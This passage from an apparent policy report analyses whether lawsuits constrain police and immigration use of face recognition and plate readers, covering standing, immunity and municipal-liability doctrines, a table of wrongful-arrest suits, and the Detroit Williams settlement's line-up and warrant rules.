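The weak evidence that liability changes ordinary policing may understate its potential effect on surveillance purchases. An officer may decide to use force in a second or two, with no supervisor present, and a city that wants less force has to influence thousands of such decisions. A city buys face recognition software or a plate reader network by signing a contract, usually after budget discussions and legal advice. That process is much closer to the calm weighing of costs and benefits that deterrence theory assumes.

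American law also makes it easier to sue a city over a central decision than over the conduct of individual officers. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a 1978 Supreme Court case, a city is liable under Section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Plaintiffs do best when they challenge a formal policy or an act by a top official, according to Schwartz, but such claims are uncommon. Presumably, departments rarely adopt openly unconstitutional policies, and chiefs arrest and assault people less often than patrol officers do. But city leaders choose whether to install a camera network, so the two Norfolk residents could challenge that choice directly, although the judge found it lawful.

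A written rule requiring independent evidence might not stop detectives from arresting people on weak face matches. If the city's lawyers handle the suit and nobody passes the file on, the unit that runs the searches may never learn that its match was wrong. Software could make supervision easier by recording every search or refusing any without a case number, but a department that doesn't review lawsuits may not review search logs either.

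The North Carolina result seems more likely to carry over to live face recognition than to plate readers. Live scanning puts officers on the street, where people can see them, object and complain, much as drivers can after a traffic stop. Officers search plate records at a desk without the driver knowing, so fear of being sued gives them little reason to search less.

Insurers would probably put little pressure on police to limit AI surveillance. A wrongful arrest can be obvious and costly, as excessive force is, and an insurer that has paid a claim over one might well ask for a rule on face matches. But a license plate database may never lead to a claim. The largest cities mostly insure themselves, and the outside cover some of them buy is for very large judgments, which a single wrongful arrest is unlikely to produce.

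A decision to abandon a tool might last longer than the improvements at Century station, which depended on continued supervision. Once a city has cancelled a contract, it doesn't have to keep checking that its officers aren't using the system, at least if they have no access to someone else's. The city can still reverse the decision, but somebody has to propose buying the system again and find the money for it.

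## Who can get into court to challenge surveillance?

City officials can fear a lawsuit, or learn from one, only if someone can bring it. A person who suspects that the government scanned their face or followed their car must confirm that it happened, show a judge an injury the law recognises, and find a defendant the law allows them to sue. American courts turn away many surveillance claims at one of these steps without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful.

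### An app that identifies people in the street

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. The fullest public account of the app is in *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), the complaint that Illinois and the city of Chicago filed against the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The account consists of the plaintiffs' allegations, though many of them are based on the department's own documents.

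Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, developed the app, and agents began using it around June 2025. An agent photographs someone's face or scans their fingerprints, and the app compares the result with several DHS databases. One of these draws on photographs from passports, visas and earlier border crossings, so the app can identify citizens who have never had trouble with the police or immigration authorities. Agents had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026.

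DHS first used this kind of face matching at airports and border crossings. Citizens there could decline to be photographed, and the agency deleted citizens' photographs after confirming their identity. But nobody can opt out of Mobile Fortify, and DHS keeps every photograph and fingerprint taken with it for 15 years, including those of citizens. The department acknowledged in a February 2025 privacy analysis that agents would not know a person's citizenship when they used the app. By the middle of that month, it had also withdrawn a 2023 directive that required bias testing and forbade agents to act on a face match alone.

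Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* points out that agents can scan people before they have any lawful reason to hold them, which reverses the usual order. In one incident from the complaint, two agents stopped Jesus Gutierrez, a US citizen, as he walked home from a gym in Chicago without identification. They handcuffed him in their car, scanned his face and then accepted that he was a citizen. In another, an agent appeared to photograph a 16-year-old who had been biking near his school in Aurora, Illinois. If the app stored that picture, DHS will have it until he is 31.

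### Finding out

Gutierrez knew that agents had scanned him, but many people won't know whether they have been scanned, because an agent who holds up a phone could be filming, taking an ordinary photograph or running a face search.

American law requires notice for some older kinds of surveillance. After police tap a phone under a federal court order, the judge must normally have the people named in the order notified within 90 days after the order ends. Officers who search a house with a warrant leave a copy of the warrant. No federal statute requires similar notice after a facial recognition search or a license plate lookup.

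People facing criminal charges are more likely than others to find out that police used AI surveillance on them. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the defence, which could include a face search that also returned another plausible suspect. But police usually treat a match as a lead and show the suspect's photograph to a witness. The prosecutor then relies on the witness in court, so the defence may never hear about the search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face recognition software that had produced his name, including its error rates. Such a ruling doesn't help people whom the police looked up but never charged.

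The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency and sue if it doesn't provide them. The requester doesn't have to show that the agency watched them, because being refused the records is enough of an injury to sue over. This makes a records suit by far the easiest surveillance case to bring.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an American civil rights group, has sued over Mobile Fortify, an app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. According to the group's *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*, it wants to know how often agents use the app, which databases the app searches, who sees the results and what rules apply. The group's page on the case reports no ruling or released records, so the suit doesn't seem to have produced anything public yet.

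Agencies have 20 working days to answer a records request, but delays are normal. When a children's rights group asked about ICE visits to migrant children, the agency only acknowledged the letter, according to TPM's *Immigrant Legal Resource Center et al v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Other groups have sued for records. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *ICE and CBP Surveillance Tech FOIA* describes a suit over ICE's contracts for phone-hacking software, and PetaPixel's *ACLU Sues ICE for Failing to Turn Over Records* (2026) covers one over its surveillance of people who film its agents. Biometric Update's *ICE sued for info about use of mobile biometric devices* reported a similar suit in 2017 over handheld devices that sent fingerprints and photographs to government databases. That suit did not keep ICE from using a more powerful tool eight years later.

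Even a successful records suit usually produces policies and contracts rather than the names of people the agency has scanned. Agencies may also withhold details of investigative techniques if publishing them would help people evade the law. The Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents request their own files, but law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their databases from these requests.

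Lawsuits about other issues sometimes reveal more about surveillance. Court records from a Maine case brought by a person who observed ICE operations show how the agency's file on someone can feed into border screening (Kimery 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). In July 2026 advocates sued DHS directly over such files, alleging that it had secretly collected personal data on people who document ICE's work (Wilkins, *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*).

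### Showing the right kind of injury

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means showing that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order could remedy it. Three Supreme Court cases make standing hard to establish for people who object to surveillance.

In 1976 Los Angeles police officers stopped Adolph Lyons for a broken tail light and put him in a chokehold until he passed out. He sued for damages and for an injunction against using the hold on people who posed no serious threat. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that he could seek damages but not an injunction, because he couldn't show a "real and immediate" threat that officers would choke him again.

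If agents used Mobile Fortify 100,000 times in about seven months, that is roughly 170,000 uses a year in a country of about 340 million people, or one for every 2,000 residents. Someone 50 times as likely as average to be scanned would still have about a one in 40 chance in the next year, which a judge could easily find too low. Agents will almost certainly scan more people, but no particular person can show that they will be one of them.

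In September 2025 the Supreme Court paused an order that had limited immigration stops in Los Angeles. The majority gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, relying on *Lyons*, wrote that people whom agents had stopped before probably lacked standing because they had no good reason to expect to be stopped again.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) deals with people who don't know whether they are being watched. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, some of whom were probably their clients and sources. The Court, again by five to four, required a future injury to be "certainly impending". It found that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do it, get a secret court's approval and succeed in intercepting the communications,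 and that their own conversations would be among those collected. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

A few months later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked a secret order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its call records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the government had its data, which the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had been unable to do. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the ACLU had standing and that the statute did not authorise the bulk collection. Congress ended the programme within weeks.

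*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerns people who know that a database is wrong about them but have not yet suffered for it. The credit reporting company TransUnion compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked the files of people whose names matched. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose files the company had sent to other businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a false label that nobody outside the company had seen was not a concrete harm.

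A false face match that sits unused in a government file closely resembles the second group's situation in *TransUnion*. The comparison is limited because those plaintiffs relied on a consumer statute, while an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment is an injury in itself. For a face scan in public, the harder question is whether a judge would consider it a search.

Plaintiffs may be able to get around *Lyons* when the government keeps their data. Someone whose photograph is in a DHS database for 15 years can argue that the injury is still going on and ask a court to order the photograph deleted. The plaintiffs in *Tabbaa v. Chertoff* (2007) asked for this kind of order. They were US citizens whom border officers had held, photographed and fingerprinted after they attended an Islamic conference in Toronto. The government did not dispute their standing, but they lost because the court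 found the searches lawful.

### Illinois and Chicago try

Illinois and Chicago had lawyers, money and evidence that few individuals could match. They filed suit on 12 January 2026 and asked the court to stop the face scanning, roving patrols, arrests without warrants and use of riot control weapons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* lists three legal grounds: that the deployment of border agents violated powers the Constitution reserves to the states, that Congress had not authorised it, and that it broke the statute on how agencies make decisions.

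On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case for lack of standing. Courts assess standing as of the day a suit is filed, and by 12 January most of the agents had left for Minnesota. Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026) reports that an appeals court had already thrown out one of her earlier orders, which limited agents' use of force, over similar doubts. Ellis told the plaintiffs she was not condoning the agents' conduct. According to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted in Miller's *Isabel's afternoon roundup* (2026), they may file a new complaint by 1 February 2027, and she advised them to limit it to policies that agents are actively enforcing when they file. After more than ten months, the case has produced no ruling on whether the scans are lawful.

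The timing of the suit mattered a great deal. If a defendant stops a practice after being sued, a court usually won't drop the case unless the defendant proves that the practice won't resume. If the practice stopped before the suit, the plaintiff has to prove that it will resume. A complaint filed in October 2025, when agents were busy in Chicago, might therefore have survived. Gathering evidence and writing a 103-page complaint takes time, so an agency that moves its operations to a new city every few months can leave before plaintiffs are ready to sue, even if it isn't trying to avoid lawsuits.

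A new complaint about Mobile Fortify alone might do better. DHS never limited the app to the Chicago surge, which has died down, but Illinois would need evidence that agents are still scanning people in the state. It would also have to show that the scanning harms the state itself, for instance by interfering with its public programmes, because a state generally can't sue the federal government just to protect its residents.

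### The European rule

The European Court of Human Rights lets people challenge secret surveillance without proving that anyone watched them. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers complained about a law that allowed the authorities to open letters and listen to phone calls. The judges heard the case even though the government said it had never put any of them under surveillance. They reasoned that a secret measure would otherwise escape review because its targets could not know about it.

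In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights set out when people can challenge a secret surveillance law without proving they were watched. The law must be one that could affect the applicant, either because it targets a group they belong to or because it covers everyone who uses a service. If the country offers no effective remedy, the applicant needs to show nothing more. If it does, the applicant must also show that their personal situation puts them at risk of surveillance. Zakharov, a publisher, had no proof that the security service had listened to his calls, but he won because Russian law gave the service direct access to mobile phone networks with too few safeguards.

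The *Clapper* plaintiffs would probably have had their case heard under this test, though they might still have lost, as the applicants in *Klass* did when the court decided that Germany's safeguards were good enough. The route is also slow, and Zakharov waited nine years for his judgment. But a court that hears the case has to examine the safeguards, a question Judge Ellis never reached in Illinois.

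### Getting past immunity

A person with standing to claim damages still needs a defendant who can be made to pay. After an arrest by local police, the obvious defendant is the officer, who will usually raise qualified immunity. A court then asks whether the officer violated a constitutional right and whether that right was "clearly established" at the time. A right usually counts as clearly established only if an earlier case had facts so similar that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful.

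New technology makes qualified immunity harder to overcome. It is well established that police need probable cause to arrest someone, but there is little case law on how much a face match contributes to it. Since 2009 judges have also been free to grant immunity without deciding whether the police acted lawfully. A judge can therefore dismiss a suit because no earlier case covers face searches, which leaves the next plaintiff without a precedent too. Immunity isn't automatic, and a judge in Kentucky refused it in November 2026 in a case about an arrest after a face match.

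Qualified immunity decides fewer cases than its reputation suggests. Schwartz's *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017) examined the dockets of almost 1,200 civil rights suits in five federal districts. Defendants could have raised the defence in 979 of them, and courts dismissed 38 of those (3.9 percent) on that ground.

Schwartz's figures count only suits that people filed. In *After Qualified Immunity*, Schwartz (2020) quotes two defenders of the doctrine, Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker, who suggest that its main effect may be to discourage people from suing at all. She seems to accept part of this, since she thinks there would be more suits without the doctrine. Her figures also cover all kinds of civil rights claims, most of them about familiar police conduct. Immunity probably matters more for surveillance claims, which have fewer earlier cases to cite.

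### When the city itself is liable

A city can't claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell* a plaintiff has to trace the violation to its policy or custom. There are four ways to do this:

- officers followed an official policy;
- an official with final authority over the matter made the decision;
- the practice was so common that it amounted to a custom;
- the city failed to train its officers and was deliberately indifferent to the likely results.

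The last two usually require evidence of a pattern. The plaintiff in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) had spent 14 years on death row after prosecutors hid a lab report. The Supreme Court threw out his $14 million award against the New Orleans district attorney's office because he had not shown a pattern of similar violations by untrained prosecutors.

Suppose a detective arrests the wrong person on a weak face match. If the city had a written rule that allowed arrests on a match alone, the victim would have a good claim against it. If the city had no rule, the victim would need to find other people its detectives had misidentified, who may not know that software was involved. So a city may be harder to sue if it has no written policy than if it has a bad one. If the claim against the city fails and the officer has immunity, the victim gets nothing from either.

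### Federal agents

Section 1983 covers only state and local officials, so Gutierrez could not use it against the federal agents who handcuffed him. The federal counterpart is a *Bivens* claim, which the Supreme Court has made nearly unavailable. The Court allowed such claims in three cases between 1971 and 1980 and has refused every new kind since.

*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) is the case closest to immigration enforcement. Robert Boule, who owned an inn beside the Canadian border, accused a Border Patrol agent of throwing him to the ground on his own property. The Court ruled that he could not sue for damages. It said judges should not allow a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow it. It also considered the Border Patrol's internal complaints process an adequate alternative, even though Boule could not get money through it.

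That leaves the Federal Tort Claims Act, under which people can sue the United States for ordinary wrongs such as assault or false imprisonment. The claimant must first ask the agency for money and usually wait up to six months for an answer. There is no jury, and punitive damages are not available. Gutierrez might have a claim for being handcuffed. A claim for the scan would be harder, because the Act does not cover violations of the Constitution as such, and few states treat a photograph taken in the street as a wrong.

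An injunction is still possible in principle, and immunity is no defence to one. But under *Lyons*, people can't get an injunction unless they can show that the harm will recur. Lyons himself could at least seek damages. Someone whom federal agents scan once and release may be unable to get damages or an injunction.

In national security cases, the government can also withhold evidence that it claims would reveal state secrets. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency over its interception of internet traffic and offered enough evidence of standing to go to trial. In 2021 an appeals court ended the case anyway, because the government could not defend itself without disclosing secrets. Local police can't use this privilege, and it would be awkward to invoke for Mobile Fortify, since so much about the app is already public.

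Illinois has tried to fill the gap with state laws that let people sue immigration agents. The federal government sued to block the laws, and in August 2026 a judge refused to end the government's case early (Bilyk 2026, *Judge*).

The gap may widen. According to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), ICE wants to give its face recognition tool to thousands of local police officers. People can normally sue local officers under Section 1983, but when those officers enforce immigration law under a formal agreement with ICE, federal law treats them as federal officers for purposes of liability and immunity. A resident scanned by a city police officer under such an agreement would face the same obstacles as Boule.

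## What have people wrongly arrested after a face match won?

People arrested on a false face match are better placed to sue than almost anyone else who objects to AI surveillance. Every court recognises an arrest as an injury, and the officers usually work for a city or county, so Section 1983 applies. If individual lawsuits constrain face recognition anywhere, they should do so in these cases.

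The ACLU keeps the most complete public list of these arrests in the United States, which had reached 15 by June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). None of the 15 was in Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024, so the known total is at least 16. Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026.

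All of these figures are minimums, because nobody has to report a wrongful arrest and police often don't disclose that they used the software. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Miami police ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024. The searches led to at least 186 arrests, and fewer than 7 percent of defendants learned that police had used the technology. If that share holds for all 186 arrests, at most 13 people knew. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) quotes a slide used to train Chicago police officers not to let the software "become exculpatory evidence".

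Even the police may not know that a name came from software. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. Someone had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed the thief's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but police in the other two heard only that she had been "recognized". She was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail. Her case became public only in 2026.

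The growing total doesn't show that police are making more of these mistakes, because cases can take years to become public. Of the arrests with known dates, two or three happened each year from 2021 to 2025, and more from the later years may still emerge.

### Nine lawsuits

The table shows nine of the people who sued, with the position in early December 2026.

| Plaintiff and place | Time held | Main claims | Result | Payment | Time from filing to result | Change in police rules |
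|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | 30 hours | Unlawful arrest, poor training, race discrimination | Settled June 2024 | $300,000, plus legal fees | 3 years 2 months | Yes, enforceable in court until 2028 |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | Almost three days | Unlawful arrest | No confirmed outcome | None confirmed | Unclear | None confirmed |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | 11 hours | Unlawful arrest and prosecution | Judge ruled for the detective, August 2025 | None | 2 years | Police chief announced new line-up rules days after she sued |
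| Nijeer Parks, Woodbridge, New Jersey | About 10 days | Unlawful arrest | Settled | $300,000 reported | Unclear | None known |
| Randal Reid, Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Six days | Unlawful arrest | No confirmed outcome | None confirmed | Unclear | None known |
| Jason Killinger, Reno, Nevada | Less than a day | Unlawful arrest, poor training | Pending | None from the city | Pending | None known |
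| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach, Florida | One night | Unlawful arrest; also asks for new rules | Pending | None yet | Filed June 2026 | None yet |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota | About six months | Arrest without corroborating evidence | Pending | None yet; seeks $10 million | Filed September 2026 | None yet |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Florence, Kentucky | Unclear | False arrest, malicious prosecution | Pending; judge refused immunity, November 2026 | None yet | Filed 2026 | None yet |

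Only two of the nine suits have a known payment. The Parks figure comes from *AI facial recognition wrongful arrests*, a web page about liability claims and a weak source. If the figure is right, Parks received the same sum as Williams for about eight times as long in custody, or about $1,250 an hour compared with $10,000.

The sums at stake may be rising. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children. Fargo police wanted her for bank thefts in North Dakota. Her complaint alleges that the police treated the face match as probable cause without any other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). Her demand for $10 million is only an opening figure, but a jury could reasonably award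 much more for six months in jail than for 30 hours.

Some victims learn about the face match too late to sue easily. Section 1983 borrows each state's time limit for personal injury claims, which is three years in Maryland. Prosecutors dropped the last charges against Kimberlee Williams in December 2021. In 2026, instead of suing, the ACLU sent letters on her behalf to three Maryland police departments, asking for accountability and new policies. A judge might extend the deadline for someone whom the police did not tell about the match, but she would have to win that argument before the court considered whether her arrest was lawful.

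Victims can also struggle to recover money from the city. A casino's face recognition system wrongly flagged Jason Killinger, and a Reno officer arrested him. Burt (2026) explains in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's own liability depends on how it trained its officers, which is the hardest way to hold a city liable under *Monell*.

### How a blurry picture led to Robert Williams's arrest

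In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, who ran a face search. The search returned an expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match.

A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor was not there on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor video. She picked Williams. The detective applied for an arrest warrant but left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the line-up were.

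The only evidence the police had against Williams was that he resembled the man in the picture. The software had chosen him for that resemblance, so the contractor's agreement that he looked like the man only seemed to be separate evidence. An ordinary line-up tests a witness's memory against a suspect whom the police found some other way. Here, the computer had searched a huge database for a lookalike, who was then placed among people whom nobody had chosen for their resemblance to the thief. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, called it "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*.

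In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in a crowded, dirty cell. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the police admitted that their work had been "shoddy".

At first Williams wanted only an apology and a change of policy. When he got neither to his satisfaction, he sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021, with help from the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic. The case was slow and unpleasant for him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* shows that his lawyers had to get a court order for documents in 2022 and asked for sanctions against the city in 2023. That year the judge also granted the defendants' request to make Williams undergo a mental examination, over his lawyers' objections. The parties settled on 28 June 2024.

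Williams probably could not have won new police rules at trial. Under *Lyons*, he would have had to show that Detroit was likely to arrest him by mistake again, and it was not. In a settlement, the two sides can agree to anything lawful, so a plaintiff can get new rules by refusing to settle for money alone. It helps to have lawyers who want the rules as much as the client does, because a private lawyer who takes a share of the award has little to gain from a clause about line-ups.

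### What the settlement requires

The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* describes the terms. On searches, line-ups and warrants, the police agreed to these rules:

- Detectives may not hold a line-up on a face match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- They may never seek an arrest warrant on a face match plus a line-up. They must document other steps that establish probable cause, and two supervisors must sign off.
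- The line-up may not use the photo that the software returned, and nobody may tell the witness that software produced a lead.
- The witness must see one photo at a time and say how confident they are in any identification.
- Whoever requests or runs a search must record the quality of the image. They must also record how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up.
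- If prosecutors charge anyone in a case where police used face recognition, the police must give them these records, which the defence may then obtain.

The record of other photos can help show that a match is unreliable. Suppose the database holds six photos of a man and the search returns only one, taken years ago in bad light. That suggests the software matched the picture's lighting or angle rather than his face. Without the form, nobody outside the police would know about the other five.

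Showing photos one at a time also matters, because a witness who sees six faces together tends to choose the one most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't there. When the witness sees one face at a time, they have to compare each one with their memory of the culprit.

Under these rules, the police could not have held the line-up that led to Williams's arrest, because only the match connected him to the shop. They would have had to look for other evidence, such as where he was on the day of the theft.

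The settlement also covers people who never sued. Detroit must audit every case since February 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up, the police must tell the prosecutor. The weakness is that a convicted person depends on the prosecutor to pass this on. The ACLU's page on the case includes depositions, expert reports and the agreement, but no results from the audit.

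### Detroit before and after

Detroit had some rules before it settled with Williams. According to the ACLU, it had no policy on face recognition when police ran the search that produced his name. In September 2019, after months of public protest, its civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. That was before officers arrested Williams and before anyone had sued over a false match. In its statement to Michigan Public, the department describes a policy that requires three sign-offs before investigators can use a match. Under that policy, a match is only a tip and cannot be the basis for naming someone a suspect.

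Those rules were in force in February 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. A face search had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photo from a line-up. The detective had technically followed the "tip only" rule because the victim had confirmed the tip, but the rule did not address how a face search distorts a line-up.

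Woodruff sued that August. Within about a week the police chief, James White, announced that detectives would need other evidence before putting someone in a line-up after a face match. Two years later a judge ruled for the detective she had sued. Woodruff received nothing, but her case seems to have changed the rules faster than Williams's did. Publicity probably caused the change, since the chief acted long before the court did. This fits Gilles's argument that lawsuits embarrass politicians.

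The settlement ten months later let a federal judge enforce protections of this kind and added the audit. The lawsuits deserve credit for the line-up rules and the enforcement, but not for the original policy.

Nobody has shown that police now run fewer searches. Weekly reports to the civilian board showed an average of about 125 searches a year before Woodruff's suit, almost all of them on Black men. The settlement doesn't limit the number of searches, and neither side's public account of it gives the number run since. The new paperwork might discourage detectives from running weak images, but it might also reassure them that a search is safe to run.

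Detroit also kept the software. In September 2020, three months after Williams's arrest became national news, the city council voted to extend the contract for about $220,000. The city later paid Williams more than that, which fits the earlier calculations, where even large awards changed the rules for using the tool but not the decision to own it.

The most important result would be fewer wrongful arrests, and the record on that is encouraging but thin. Yu and Wessler list three in Detroit from 2019 to 2023, the last of them Woodruff's, which is 0.6 a year. At that rate, Detroit would have had about 1.5 more between the settlement and December 2026. Even if the rules had made no difference, there would be roughly a one in four chance of seeing none. A mistaken arrest from 2025 could also still be unknown, as Kimberlee Williams's was for years. The stronger argument for the rules is that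 they forbid the exact steps that led to the arrests of Robert Williams and Woodruff.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Until then, Detroit may not weaken the rules and must tell the ACLU of Michigan about any change before adopting it. Afterwards, the police could keep the policy, relax it or stop enforcing it. The fall in shootings at Century station in Los Angeles lasted only while someone was watching, and there is no obvious reason to expect detectives to behave differently. But relaxing the rules would be a legal risk for Detroit. The city has paid for one wrongful arrest and agreed in writing on how to avoid others, so a later victim could argue that it knew the danger and was deliberately indifferent to it.

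### Did Williams make face recognition more acceptable?

Williams most wanted the police to stop using the technology, and he did not get that. The ACLU also opposes police use of it, and in its summary of the settlement calls any use "deeply problematic". But in the same summary it describes the rules as the best in the nation for forces that insist on using the technology, and both Williams and the ACLU hold up Detroit as a national model.

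The settlement gives opponents of face recognition a reason to worry. A police chief who wants the software can now promise to follow rules that the ACLU negotiated, and a council that might have voted no may vote yes. The settlement also shifts the argument from whether police should search faces at all to how many supervisors should sign off. Future wrongful arrests can then look like failures to follow good rules rather than reasons to drop the software.

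This objection makes a doubtful assumption about what would have happened without the settlement. Detroit showed no sign of giving up the software, and Williams's demand that it do so failed. The city would probably have kept using face recognition under weaker rules that no court could enforce. By Yu and Wessler's count, more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use through legislation, and Williams's settlement did not prevent other councils from doing the same.

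Laperruque thinks police reliance on face recognition is increasing, but there is no evidence that the settlement is the reason. If the settlement had made the tool respectable, police chiefs would probably advertise that they follow Detroit's rules, and few seem to.

### The ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Unlike a settlement, which binds only the parties, a court ruling can affect other police forces. The most important ruling on false matches so far came from a federal judge in Kentucky on 6 November 2026. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Kilmer is accused of relying solely on face recognition to identify Osorio as that man. Police arrested and jailed Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he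 showed that he had not been at the bank.

Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution does not allow an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This follows because a face search puts someone at the top of the list even if the culprit isn't in the database. A high rank is a good reason to investigate a person, but on its own it is too weak as evidence that the person was at the bank to give probable cause.

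Osorio faced another obstacle because the detective had a warrant, which normally protects an officer who relies on it. That protection fails if the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate about something that mattered. A court then asks whether a complete account would have established probable cause. Meredith saw "good reason" to think there would have been no probable cause if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

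Kilmer argued that he had not violated any clearly established right. That argument might have succeeded if the judge had looked for an earlier case about face matches. But the rules against arresting people without probable cause and against misleading a magistrate are old. If those are the rules that count, it doesn't matter that the weak evidence came from software.

The decision is provisional. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, can claim immunity again once both sides have produced evidence. He can also appeal the refusal immediately. An appeal would carry some risk for the police, because a loss would set a precedent for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, where officers could no longer claim the law was unclear.

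The Kentucky ruling would not clearly have helped Woodruff, because a witness had picked her out of a line-up. In its brief supporting her, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search result is unreliable. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. If courts accept a line-up as corroboration, detectives can satisfy the ruling by holding the same kind of line-up that went wrong in Detroit. The Detroit settlement bars this only in that city.

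According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that treated a match as a lead that could not establish identity on its own. Such a policy still leaves the detective to decide when there is enough evidence to seek an arrest. The magistrate could have stopped the arrest but was not given all the relevant facts. Detroit's settlement requires two supervisors to approve a warrant request, and they must see evidence independent of the match.

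A written policy like Florence's can also protect a city from a *Monell* claim. Florence's policy forbade what Osorio says the detective did, which leaves Osorio with a claim against one officer.

Some policies include a clause meant to keep them from helping people who sue. The Kentucky League of Cities, which represents the state's local governments, publishes a model policy for police. Its *Facial Recognition* (2023) opens with a statement that it "does not enlarge an employee's civil liability in any way". Under the 2025 revision, a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Lawyers routinely write such clauses, which cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights. But the clauses fit Epp's finding that liability spreads written policies, and Schwartz's doubts about whether those policies change much.

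### Have other forces copied Detroit?

There is little sign that other police departments are copying Detroit's rules, and Yu and Wessler name none that has adopted them. They say Indiana has put a similar protection into state law, and a committee of the New Jersey legislature has advanced a bill to limit face matches in arrest warrants. If legislatures are the ones copying, the settlement may matter more as a model for lawmakers than as a warning to police chiefs.

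Police elsewhere have kept making the same mistakes. At least five of the known arrests came after Detroit settled, although some of the investigations may have started earlier. Police made these arrests in Florida, Arizona and New York, and on a warrant from North Dakota. Robert Dillon's arrest most resembles Williams's. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A face search on grainy pictures returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, and a restaurant employee picked him from a line-up.

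The police had good reasons to doubt the match, according to the ACLU. An employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, and Dillon said he had never been to the town. A search of license plate records found no record of his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime. The police did not tell the court any of this when they applied for the warrant. Dillon spent a night in jail, had to pledge the title to his truck to get out, and lost income during months of prosecution.

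In the same part of Florida, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a North Carolina father after another wrong match. He spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts his financial loss at $45,000.

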